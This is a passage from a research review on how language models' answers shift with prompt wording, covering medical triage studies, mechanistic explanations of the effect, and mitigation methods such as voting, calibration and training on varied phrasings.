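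That comparison can't show how consistent physicians are, because the researchers kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. The majority advice changed in 9.4% to 26.5% of the cases with a new tone, depending on the question and the type of rewriting. Different physicians read the two versions, and no second panel read the identical text, so some of those changes may come from the choice of physicians rather than the tone.

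The evidence on the models has a similar gap, since it lacks a control in which GPT-4o paraphrases the case neutrally. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 also lost an average of 15.0 and 10.4 points when only the patient's gender was changed or removed. Losses this large after such different edits may have a common cause, such as GPT-4o having rewritten the text at all. The control would have tested this. In Yang, Levy and colleagues' study of MedQA cases, a neutral paraphrase changed almost as many of DeepSeek-R1's answers as swapping the patient's gender did.

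MedGemma's small loss in accuracy doesn't show that it is reliable, because it was right only 74.2% of the time on the original texts. A program that always gave the more common answer to each question would have scored between 83.8% and 85.5%. MedGemma was also the only model with a consistent and significant gap between men and women, giving female patients less accurate advice on whether to come in.

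### Unnecessary and missed care

A wrong answer to these questions can send a healthy person for a scan or keep a sick one at home. On the original texts, most of the models recommended unneeded care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the texts often increased this tendency. Although Qwen2.5 recommended relatively little unneeded care on the question about managing at home, some rewrites made it miss more of the care that patients needed. DeepSeek-R1 often made both kinds of error when deciding on visits and tests.

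Hedged wording could shift the models' advice in either direction. In one message, a person reported stomach pain after a spicy lunch, with diarrhea and constipation at the same time. Most of the physicians saw no need for a test or referral, and all five models agreed. When the message was changed to say that the person "might have" both symptoms, all five models recommended a test or referral.

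In the other case, a cancer patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing and asked whether it was a side effect of the treatment. In the hedged version, the patient mentioned "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. The physicians wanted the patient to come in and have a test or referral for both versions. Four of the five models dropped both recommendations after the change.

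The rewriting model changed some details of these texts. "Some difficulty swallowing" sounds milder than "difficulty swallowing", and someone who says they "might have" a symptom gives less information than someone who says they have it. Gourabathina and colleagues also acknowledge that the physicians' yes-or-no answers can miss a change in urgency. Even so, a slightly milder description is a poor reason to stop recommending a visit when most physicians still want to see the patient. A simple correction, such as telling patients to sound more confident, would not work, because hedging led to too much care in one of the two cases and too little in the other.

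Two earlier studies by the same group reached similar conclusions. Yun and colleagues report that in the first, from 2025, treatment recommendations shifted by an average of 7% to 9% after tone, sentence structure and demographic details were changed. The second, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), compared four older models, including GPT-4, with 36 medical students on 800 texts. The students recommended managing the condition at home about 37 percentage points more often than the models did.

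Gourabathina and colleagues also concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students, but their measure makes this uncertain. They used mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the rewritten one. It depends on how varied the answers are as well as on how often they change. For example, a model that recommends tests for 98% of patients and never changes an answer would score only 0.14 bits. A student who recommends tests for 60% of patients and changes one answer in ten would score about 0.5 bits and appear more stable. The models in this study did recommend tests for nearly everyone.

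The rewriting was also cruder than in the 2026 study. A small model, Llama 3 8B, produced the new versions and was told to add words such as "wow" and "woah". The medical students agreed with one another much less than the physicians in the later study did, so the students are a weaker standard of comparison.

In one comparison, however, the students' advice changed more than the models'. The researchers turned some cases into a simulated conversation between doctor and patient, and then into a summary of what the patient had said. The students recommended fewer tests and more self-care after reading the new formats, while the models' advice hardly changed. Summarizing can remove clinical details, so the students may have been responding to missing information.

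### Exam questions with verified paraphrases

Exam questions have known answers, so researchers can focus on checking whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Similarity scores like those in *Brittlebench* are a poor check because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar.

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions from MedQA and 100 from DiagnosisQA, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite each in ten ways. The changes included expanding abbreviations, reordering sentences and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. The answer options stayed the same.

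The paraphrases then went through three stages:

1. Three small models trained on natural language inference judged whether the paraphrase followed from the original and the original from the paraphrase. A paraphrase passed if at least two of them gave both directions a probability of at least 85%. This requirement catches lost details, since "chest pain" follows from "severe chest pain" but not the other way round.
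2. GPT-5.2 and a medical model looked for changes in symptoms, test results, medication, timing and negation.
3. A licensed clinician reviewed the paraphrases separately and reconsidered any that the models had rejected.

Of the 2,000 paraphrases, 1,776 passed the first stage and 1,761 remained at the end. More than a tenth failed, even though GPT-4o mini had been prompted to keep every clinical fact, but the first stage may have rejected some valid paraphrases. A single clinician made the final decisions.

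If V(p) is the set of accepted paraphrases of question p and M(p) the model's answer, the sensitivity of M on that question is the share of paraphrases that change the answer:

S(p) = (1/|V(p)|) Σ 1[M(p) ≠ M(p′)]

The sum runs over the paraphrases p′ in V(p), and 1[…] is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. Across 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the average was between 7% and 17%. Each model was right with at least one wording and wrong with another on 15% to 37% of the questions.

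Answer changes caused by paraphrasing cluster on certain questions. On MedQA, an average of 12% of paraphrases changed the answer given by the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1. If every paraphrase of every question carried this risk independently, about two thirds of the questions would have at least one changed answer among nine paraphrases. Correctness changed on only 26%. That figure leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. A model apparently favors one answer strongly on many questions and is close to a tie on others, where almost any rewording can change its answer.

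Rewording the question itself had one of the largest effects, and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones also changed many answers, especially on MedQA. Abbreviations and the choice between active and passive voice mattered less. Medical training did not reliably make models more consistent. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical had the highest MedQA accuracy of all 16 models, at 72%, but was also the least consistent on that test, switching between right and wrong answers on 37% of the questions. The smallest version of Qwen2.5 was the most consistent by this measure, but its accuracy was only 29%.

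These percentages are probably higher than a user of the same models would see. Alkaeed and colleagues took the most probable option letter right after the prompt as the model's answer. This removes sampling noise, but Hua and colleagues found that it exaggerates sensitivity. Alkaeed and colleagues also compressed the models to save memory. At full precision, Llama 3.1's average on DiagnosisQA was 3% instead of 7%, and the share of questions with changes in correctness was 12% instead of 20%. The difference was smaller for most other models.

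Their paper also wrongly credits Hager and colleagues with finding that phrasing changes clinical performance by 8% to 50%. Hager and colleagues cite that range from other research on tasks outside medicine.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, tested four image-reading models on multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tissue. Here too, paraphrasing had no measurable effect on accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers, depending on the model.

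### Replacing the right option with "none of the other answers"

In another test, Bedi and colleagues (2025) left the cases in medical exam questions unchanged but replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers." The new option is correct, so a model with the relevant medical knowledge should reject the others and choose it. Gourabathina and colleagues report that the models' accuracy fell substantially in this test.

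This change creates a new task rather than rewording the old one. A model can normally succeed by choosing the most plausible option, but now it has to decide that none is good enough. People may also find this difficult, particularly when a question asks for the best next step and one of the remaining options is reasonable. A drop in accuracy therefore suggests that a model's score depended on having the right option to recognize, but it does not prove that the model had memorized the original answer.

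Zhang and colleagues found that SlideChat, a model built to answer questions about tissue slides, scored 74.8% on the ordinary questions. When "none of the above" replaced the right option, it scored below 40.7%, the score from always choosing the most common answer letter.

SlideChat also scored 74.4% without the slide. Its underlying language model scored only 43.5% without the slide, so SlideChat had apparently learned from its training data which answers usually go with which questions. SlideChat was also the most consistent of the four models when the wording changed, even though its answers hardly depended on the patient's tissue.

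### What people leave out of their messages

Complete, carefully worded cases are unrealistic. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios, then said what kind of care was needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind that choice. Three groups each talked to one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

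When the models received the full text of the scenarios, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models, and the two groups were about equally good at choosing the level of care.

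The researchers read 30 of the conversations to look for causes. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information needed, and in seven of those the user mentioned further symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether a symptom could be "related to stress", which limited what the model could usefully answer. In other cases the model focused on a minor detail. For example, one response was mainly about Saudi Arabia, which the user had only mentioned in passing.

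Incomplete messages explain only part of the gap. During the conversations, the three models named a relevant condition in an average of about 69% of cases, 26 points lower than when they were given the full scenario. Participants named one in their final answers less often still, by at least another 34 points. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct. People were not much better than chance at picking out the right ones, a problem that would have remained even if the models were insensitive to wording.

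Wording may still have mattered in some conversations. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Each message received only one response, so the difference could come from the wording or from randomness in how responses are sampled.

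Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users did. Their results varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did. Simulated users' performance on a scenario did not predict how well real people would name its conditions.

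Most research on medical wording relies on texts that a model has written or edited. GPT-4o can add "maybe" to a complete description, for example, but a real patient might leave out the most important symptom. These controlled studies isolate the effect of wording, but they probably cover only a small part of the variation in what patients write.

### Results on newer models

Most of these experiments used models that newer ones now outperform. The conversations in the trial by Bean and colleagues took place between August and October 2024. *Sense and Sensitivity* appeared in September 2026, but the strongest model it tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. The losses of 10 points or more in that study may therefore not apply to current models.

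The best evidence on more recent commercial models comes from the study of framing, which tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model's answers agreed less often between the positive and negative versions of a question than between repeats of the same version. Freyer and colleagues tested the newer GPT-6.1 Sol on MedQA, but with only one wording of each question.

A more accurate model does not necessarily give steadier advice. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, GPT-4o was more accurate than the other models and the physicians, but adding a few intensifiers lowered its accuracy more than Llama 3.3's. In the trial, some models scored over 80% on MedQA questions about the conditions in a scenario that fewer than 20% of their users got right.

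## Why models react to wording

Researchers have traced prompt sensitivity to the training objective, the model's internal states and the way training adjusts the weights. These causes can operate together, and researchers cannot yet use any of them to predict which rewording will change which answer.

### Predicting text rather than meaning

Training on text adjusts a model's weights to reduce the sum of −log P(next token | text so far) over a large collection of documents. No term in that sum compares two phrasings of the same question, so training does not directly penalize a model for answering them differently. Treating some phrasings differently even improves its predictions, because people write "heart attack" in conversation and "myocardial infarction" in clinical notes, and different words tend to follow. A model that predicts text well has to respond to such cues, even when a user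 wants the same answer to both phrasings.

The same training spreads probability across different wordings of the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", and the wrong ones include "puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that isn't among the options. That leaves little for the rare phrase "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher. A reworded prompt that shifts probability between "bathtub" and "whirlpool bath" could therefore change which option the model chooses, even if most of the probability stays on the same idea.

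Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a short cue, much as Brown and colleagues had done with GPT-3. Across 15 film-review templates, the correction raised the average accuracy of all eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models tested. But the standard deviation between templates rose for seven of them, although it should have fallen if competition caused most of the sensitivity to wording. Part of that rise may come from better accuracy, because several smaller models had started near chance, where templates have little room to differ. For the largest model, the standard deviation fell, but only from 15.7 to 14.0 points.

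A second experiment removed the competition by reversing the questions. In the original version, GPT-3 had to complete "The bar closed because" with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM", and it wrongly gave "it was crowded" the higher probability. The reversed version compared the probability of "the bar closed" after each cause. GPT-3 now scored the same words both times, and their probability was higher after "it was 3 AM".

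Holtzman and colleagues took the overall results as evidence that competition was the main reason ordinary scoring did worse than their correction. But reversing the questions raised ordinary scoring's average accuracy across the eight models only from 71.9% to 72.7%, and lowered the largest model's accuracy from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences can be less natural, which may hide some of the benefit.

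*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that competition between synonyms cannot change a model's choice when the probability outside the answer options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 55% and "puddle" 35%, counting the remaining 10% as synonyms of "puddle" would raise it to only 45%.

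Listing the options in the prompt and adding one solved example met this condition for most questions. With instruction-tuned models and two examples, competition from synonyms could have affected at most 5% of answers on each of three datasets. Many studies of prompt sensitivity list the options, so synonyms probably explain little of the sensitivity they found in instruction-tuned models. However, listing the options made some models without instruction tuning, such as OPT 30B, substantially less accurate.

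### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

A prompt's own words can be more or less familiar to a model. Perplexity measures this for a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

The more predictable a text is to a model, the lower its perplexity. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) started with a few handwritten prompts and created more by paraphrasing them with GPT-3 and translating them into another language and back. Prompts with lower perplexity did better on a wide range of tasks.

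This fits the results of Sun and colleagues, in which models lost accuracy when graduate students phrased the instructions in unfamiliar ways. The rule covers only reasonable prompts related to the task, since irrelevant text, such as a remark about the weather, can also be easy to predict. It is also a correlation, and common phrasings may do better because they are clearer. Familiarity seems a poor explanation for some large gaps, such as the difference in PaLM 2-L's scores between two requests to work in steps, both written in ordinary English.

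### Grouping prompts by their words

Each layer of a network turns every token into a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer uses. If two phrasings of a question led to nearly the same hidden state, the model would usually answer them alike. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, cites a 2025 finding by Aissi and colleagues that models group prompts by shared words rather than shared meaning. The hidden state for "Is the film good?" would then be closer to the one for "Is the film long?" than to the one for "Would you recommend this movie?"

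Sadrieh tested whether changing this grouping makes answers steadier. The test measured how much higher the cosine similarity between hidden states was for two phrasings of one question than for two different questions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. An extra training objective applied at the end of the prompt raised this difference to 0.61 in two small models. The same objective applied at the end of the answer had given 0.21 and 0.08.

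The answers became no more consistent, and the two models' scores fell by 0.4 and 4.4 points. Grouping by words may therefore be a side effect of training rather than a cause of sensitivity to wording. The result isn't conclusive, because the experiment covered only two small models and the objective acted on the hidden state at only one position in the text.

### From a small change of prompt to a change of output

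Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two phrasings, and let f(h) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct answer. Close to any point, a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so with a single number h,

f(h₁) ≈ f(h₀) + slope × (h₁ − h₀)

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. A real hidden state has many coordinates, each with its own slope. The list of slopes is the gradient, ∇f, and the contributions of the coordinates add up:

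f(h₁) − f(h₀) ≈ ∇f(h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, which gives an approximate upper limit:

|f(h₁) − f(h₀)| ≤ ‖∇f(h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Suppose two coordinates have slopes of 0.5 and −0.2, and a rewording moves them by 1 and 2. The estimated change is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1, which multiplies the answer's probability by about 1.1. The upper limit is 0.54 × 2.24 ≈ 1.2, which would multiply it by about 3.3. A rewording can thus move the hidden state a long way with little effect on the answer if the output is not very sensitive to movement in that direction.

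Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to four billion weights, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In the version of Llama 3.2 with three billion weights, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance between templates grew from nearly 0 to about 70, which raised the upper limit on the difference in output. An image classifier, by contrast, moved images of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, so nothing keeps the difference in output near zero.

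The comparison is weaker than it looks because the image classifier's vectors were all scaled to length one, so no distance between them could exceed 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling, and it could grow simply because the vectors get longer. To show that models push same-meaning prompts apart, the experiment would have to compare the distances between them with the distances between prompts that differ in meaning. A high limit on how much the output can change also doesn't mean that it will change much, and the straight-line approximation is reliable only for small moves.

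In a more direct test, Liu and Chu replaced the hidden state for one phrasing with that for another partway through the network. In the four-billion-weight Qwen1.5, doing this a quarter of the way through reduced the average difference in log probability from 2.49 to 1.66, and doing it at three quarters reduced it to 0.73. The later replacement cut the typical ratio between the two phrasings' probabilities from about 12 to 2. The effect appeared in all 11 models. But copying one prompt's hidden state into another is almost bound to bring the outputs closer, especially near the end of the network, so the test does not explain why the states differ.

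They also found that, in all but two small GPT-2 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the raw score for the next token than the question did. This does not mean that the template usually decides the answer, because a template can lower the scores of A, B, C and D together without changing which is highest. This can happen because some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" while others stop after the last option, where the model might begin with a word instead of a letter.

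Typing errors usually moved the hidden states further than changes to spacing and punctuation, and paraphrases moved them least. Liu and Chu suggest this is because a misspelled word breaks into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact. The result is consistent with *Brittlebench*, where typos and missing words did more harm than paraphrases.

### Phrasings that pull weights in opposite directions

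Training a model on several phrasings of each question doesn't remove its sensitivity to wording, and Sadrieh examined why. For every training example, a gradient indicates how each weight should change to make the right answer more probable. When a batch contains several phrasings of the same example, ordinary training averages their gradients. In the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2, at least two phrasings had gradients in opposite directions for 57% of the weights, and averaging shrank the gradients by about a fifth.

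The 57% rate of conflict is lower than chance would produce. The training data had about five phrasings per dataset. If five phrasings pushed each weight up or down at random, at least two would push in opposite directions on 1 − 2/2⁵, or 94%, of the weights. The gradients also had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, so they mostly pointed in a similar overall direction. Conflict was greatest in the early layers, which are closest to the input words.

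When Sadrieh combined only the gradients that would move a weight in the same direction, variation between phrasings roughly halved in two small models, which suggests that conflicts between gradients matter. The benefit disappeared in two models with eight billion weights, where training changed only a small set of added weights. Conflicting gradients can't be the original source of sensitivity, because models are sensitive to wording before anyone trains them on several phrasings. But the conflicts may help explain why such training removes only part of the sensitivity.

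### No phrasing is best for every question

A phrasing can be better overall, or it can help with some questions and hurt with others. Sadrieh separated these effects with two gaps. The first is the difference between the best and worst phrasing's average score on a dataset. The second is the difference between the best and worst result on each single question, averaged over all questions. The share that no fixed ranking of phrasings can explain is

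1 − (gap between phrasing averages) / (average gap within a question)

The share would be zero if the same phrasing were best and the same one worst on every question. In the earlier table of four questions and four phrasings, every phrasing scored 50%, so the first gap is zero. The second gap is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5, so the share is 100%.

Across 11 datasets and four models that Sadrieh had trained in various ways, this share of the gap between the best and worst results averaged 54%. It was over 70% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few phrasings were bad for almost every question. The share was lower for larger models, falling from 66% in the smaller Qwen model to 41% in the larger one.

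One possible reason models react to wording is that a phrasing can make a particular answer more likely. A template that slightly favors "yes" improves accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes and reduces it on those whose answer is no. This would also explain how adding "please" could change GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions but hardly change its average. A phrasing's good average score therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will suit the next question.

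### Higher scores and greater stability

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for features that make some instructions more stable than others. They took 12,000 instructions, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each in ten ways, and gave all 132,000 versions to a Qwen model. Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores varied less between versions, and the best-fitting line was

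average score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

with an R² of 0.70, which means that the line accounts for 70% of the variation in average scores. The researchers call this a scaling law and suggest that quality and stability have common linguistic causes.

A ceiling on scores could produce nearly the same line by arithmetic. Suppose the highest possible score on any instruction is 94. If all versions of an instruction reach 94, the average is 94 and the standard deviation is 0. If half of them score 20 points lower, the average falls to 84 and the standard deviation rises to 10. If half score 40 points lower, the figures are 74 and 20. These points lie exactly on the line 94 − 1 × standard deviation, although the calculation uses nothing about the instructions' wording. The correlation alone can't rule out a ceiling as the cause of the result, though this example doesn't prove that it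 was.

The rewrites make this explanation more plausible. Some were paraphrases or changes of style, but others added unrelated trivia, typing errors or vague conditions such as "if applicable". A rewrite that damages an instruction lowers that instruction's average score and raises its standard deviation. Sampling noise and inconsistent scoring by the judge could also add to the variation.

Stable, high-scoring instructions more often contained technical terms and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues added such features to prompts for six kinds of task, and the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell in all six. For programming, it fell from 12.96 to 7.73 while the average rose from 77.2 to 83.2. Scores near the maximum have less room to vary, which might partly explain that drop. For creative writing, however, the standard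 deviation fell from 9.13 to 4.28 even though the average moved away from the maximum, from 78.9 to 72.6, so specific instructions apparently do reduce variation. They can also narrow the task. One improved prompt specified QuickSort, where the original had asked only for a function that sorts a list.

### People given the same changes

People also react to how a question is worded. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) asked online workers and five open models to rate how offensive a text is and to name the emotion in it, and changed the instructions in the same ways for both groups. Ten people answered each item under each version, and no one saw more than one version per task. Each model answered 100 times.

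The researchers compared the spread of answers under the original and changed instructions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The table shows some of the results for offensiveness. The last column gives the outcome of a statistical test on the people's answers.

| Change to the instructions | Models | People | Significant for people? |
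|---|---|---|---|
| A different conjunction | 0.03–0.10 | 0.31 | No |
| A plea to be careful | 0.04–0.15 | 0.30 | No |
| Labels in capitals | 0.11–0.45 | 0.30 | No |
| A typing error in the labels | 0.09–0.51 | 0.29 | No |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32 | Yes |
| A finer or coarser set of labels | 0.35–0.57 | 0.35 | Yes |

Across both tasks, the divergence averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but this does not mean people are more sensitive. Two groups of ten people will differ by chance even with identical instructions, and the figure for people was about 0.3 even when only a conjunction changed. The divergence depended much less on the kind of change for people (standard deviation 0.03) than for models (0.14). Capital letters and typing errors in the labels strongly affected some models but had no detectable effect on people's offensiveness ratings.

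Eight of the 18 wording changes across the two tasks still had a statistically significant effect on people's answers, when chance would produce about one. For emotions, these included a typing error in the labels and the plea to be careful, which hardly affected the models. Li and colleagues treated all answers as independent, although each person rated about 20 texts, so the tests probably overstate the evidence. Both tasks also depend on personal judgment, and wording might affect people less on questions with one correct answer.

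## Reducing sensitivity and checking reliability

Nobody can yet predict which rewording will change which answer, so remedies for prompt sensitivity have to work across many phrasings. Some combine or correct a model's outputs each time it answers, which requires extra computation for every question. Training the model on many phrasings takes more computation at the start but adds none when it answers. All of these methods leave some sensitivity, so anyone who relies on a model also needs a way to measure what remains.

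### Voting across phrasings

Self-consistency runs one prompt many times and takes the most common answer. This reduces sampling noise but can't correct an error that the phrasing itself causes. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time with one phrasing and 80% of the time with each of two equally good alternatives. With the first phrasing, self-consistency will probably choose the wrong answer, and taking more samples makes that more likely.

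| How the runs are divided | Vote is right with 3 runs | Vote is right with very many runs |
|---|---|---|
| All with phrasing 1 | 35% | Almost never |
| All with phrasing 2 | 90% | Almost always |
| Equally among the three phrasings | 77% | Almost always |

A user doesn't know which phrasing is the bad one. Running one randomly chosen phrasing three times gives a correct vote 71% of the time, compared with 77% for running each of the three phrasings once. With very many runs of one randomly chosen phrasing, the vote is correct only two thirds of the time, because repeating phrasing 1 makes its wrong answer more certain to win.

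If the model has learned a false fact and usually repeats it in every phrasing, no amount of voting will help.

The same idea works for the order of demonstrations. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) shuffles the demonstrations in a prompt to make five versions, adds up each label's probability across them, and picks the label with the highest total.

Another method is to take the majority verdict of several different models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, with an odd number of models, this verdict stays the same across a given set of rewordings if more than half of the models give the same verdict and keep it for every rewording in the set. The verdict can still be wrong, since three out of five models can make the same mistake.

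Voting across phrasings takes several times as much compute as a single prompt, and someone has to write the phrasings. If a model writes them, it may change the meaning, as GPT-4o mini apparently did in some of its medical paraphrases. Voting also suits short answers better than long advice, because long responses rarely match.

A developer could instead search for one good prompt and use it every time. However, *Beyond Magic Words* (2026) reports that automated prompt search mostly optimizes for accuracy, so a small paraphrase of the winning prompt can still change the results substantially. The paper's method also accounts for how well paraphrases of a prompt perform. Even a stable prompt covers only the developer's part of the text, and users will still word their questions differently.

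### Calibration, averaging and fine-tuning compared

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for reducing sensitivity to prompt format on the same 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. It tested eight open models with about 1 to 9 billion weights, using ten formats per task that differed in features such as punctuation, spacing and capital letters. Spread is the gap between the best and worst format. For three of the methods, the table shows how many of the eight models had a significantly smaller spread than with the baseline, a prompt with two demonstrations.

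| Method | How it works | Extra cost | Models with a smaller spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Corrects for answers the model favors across a batch of questions | Almost none | 6 |
| Template ensemble | Averages the answer probabilities over several formats | One run per format | 4 |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains a small set of added weights | Training, once | 1 |

Batch calibration is related to contextual calibration but estimates the bias from real questions instead of an empty input. For each possible answer y to question x, it computes

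score(y) = log P(y | x) − average of log P(y | x′) over all questions x′ in the batch

and picks the answer with the highest score. It also raised the average accuracy of all eight models. But it implicitly assumes that the possible answers are about equally common. When the researchers made one answer correct for 90% of the questions, batch calibration lost more ground than any other method. This could be a serious problem in medical screening. If most patients are healthy, a good model should favor "healthy" on average, and calibration would remove part of that justified preference.

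Averaging over templates lowered accuracy, because one bad format could distort the average. Fine-tuning gave much higher accuracy but left the spread unchanged in six models and increased it in one. Adding a fine-tuning penalty for inconsistent answers made both accuracy and spread worse.

Seleznyov and colleagues found that the models' scores varied more across formats when the models wrote their answers than when the researchers compared the probabilities of the options. For Gemma 2 9B, the average standard deviation was 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities. Hua and colleagues found the opposite for the same model on a different test, probably because Seleznyov and colleagues required written answers to match the expected text exactly, while Hua and colleagues used a judge model to identify correct answers in other forms.

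Providers of commercial models often don't share the models' output probabilities, which batch calibration and averaging require. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, Seleznyov and colleagues therefore put the answers from different prompt formats to a vote, using ten of the tasks.

| Model | Average spread, one format at a time | Average spread, voting | Accuracy, one format at a time | Accuracy, voting |
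|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 points | 1.8 points | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 points | 2.8 points | 74.1% | 74.2% |

Voting reduced the spread of scores in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but did not make the scores noticeably higher. It is less vulnerable to a bad format than averaging is, since each format has only one vote.

Both models were already much less sensitive to format than small open models, which had spreads of 16.1 points (Llama 3.1 8B) and 19.0 points (Qwen 2.5 7B) on these tasks. Without voting, however, the larger models' spreads reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

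### Training on many phrasings

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new kinds of task. They scored answers by their overlap with the correct text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smaller Llama model scored 0.210 with the worst test phrasing when trained on one phrasing per dataset. Training on all available phrasings, with one phrasing per batch, raised this to 0.363. The same change raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 0.308 to 0.449.

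The benefit was less reliable in larger models. For Llama 3.1 8B, several methods of training on many phrasings significantly lowered the score with the worst phrasing. Across all the methods tested, the gap between the best and worst phrasing was still 40% to 57% of the models' performance.

Two of the methods add a penalty to the training objective. One, called PPCL, penalizes differences between the model's output probabilities for two phrasings p and q of the same question:

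loss = prediction error + λ × JS(output for p, output for q)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two outputs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The other method, CoIN, trains the model to have similar hidden states for different phrasings of the same question and dissimilar ones for different questions.

In most cases, neither penalty did better than training on varied phrasings alone. PPCL made the Llama models' outputs more alike on the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. CoIN grouped the hidden states as intended when the text already included the correct answer, but had little effect at the end of the prompt, where the model starts answering. The comparison may be slightly unfair to both methods, because Sadrieh and Štefánik did not tune the weight of either penalty separately for each model.

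In Sadrieh's thesis, merging gradients roughly halved the variation between phrasings in two small models. Ordinary training averages the gradients from different phrasings, so if three phrasings give a weight gradients of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, it uses 0.2. The merging method first sets the smallest fifth of each phrasing's gradients to zero, then averages only the gradients in the direction with the larger total. In this example that direction is positive (0.9 against 0.3), so the result is 0.45.

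Average performance fell slightly in the small Llama model but not in the small Qwen model. Merging barely narrowed the gap in average score between the best and worst phrasings, so it mainly made answers to individual questions steadier.

Merging also needs enough memory to store a separate gradient for each phrasing. Sadrieh suspects merging failed in the two larger models because gradients for a small set of added weights can't be combined one weight at a time, but did not test a method that aligns the gradients first.

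The two papers recommend different ways of mixing phrasings. Sadrieh and Štefánik favor using a single phrasing in each batch, while the thesis found that random mixing gave the highest average score in three of the four models. The papers used different selections of phrasings for training, which may explain the difference. The evidence for including several phrasings is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of mixing them.

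Only people who can change a model's weights can use these methods. For a strong model that people use rarely, putting solved examples in the prompt may be cheaper. With four examples and no further training, Qwen3 8B averaged 0.660, compared with 0.634 after training on one phrasing per dataset and 0.673 with the best training on many phrasings. But the examples lengthen every prompt, so their cost grows with use.

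### What reasoning achieves

In the full *Brittlebench* results, asking Claude 4.5 Opus for a chain of thought made it more accurate but only slightly less sensitive to typos, deleted words and extra spaces.

| | Original questions | Edited questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a chain of thought | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| With a chain of thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

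The difference between the two losses is statistically significant, but the error rates suggest even less protection against the edits. The edits raised the error rate by 35% without a chain of thought (from 8.00% to 10.79%) and by 34% with one (from 6.98% to 9.36%). Reasoning therefore prevented some errors on both the original and edited questions, but it barely changed the proportion by which the edits increased errors.

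The researchers propose that reasoning helps only if the edits do not damage it. They had GPT-5 rate the chains' quality from 0 to 100, and the edits lowered the ratings by an average of 2.6 points. Chains that led to correct answers had higher ratings. However, GPT-5 was shown the correct answer when it rated each chain, so it may have given lower ratings to chains that led to a different answer.

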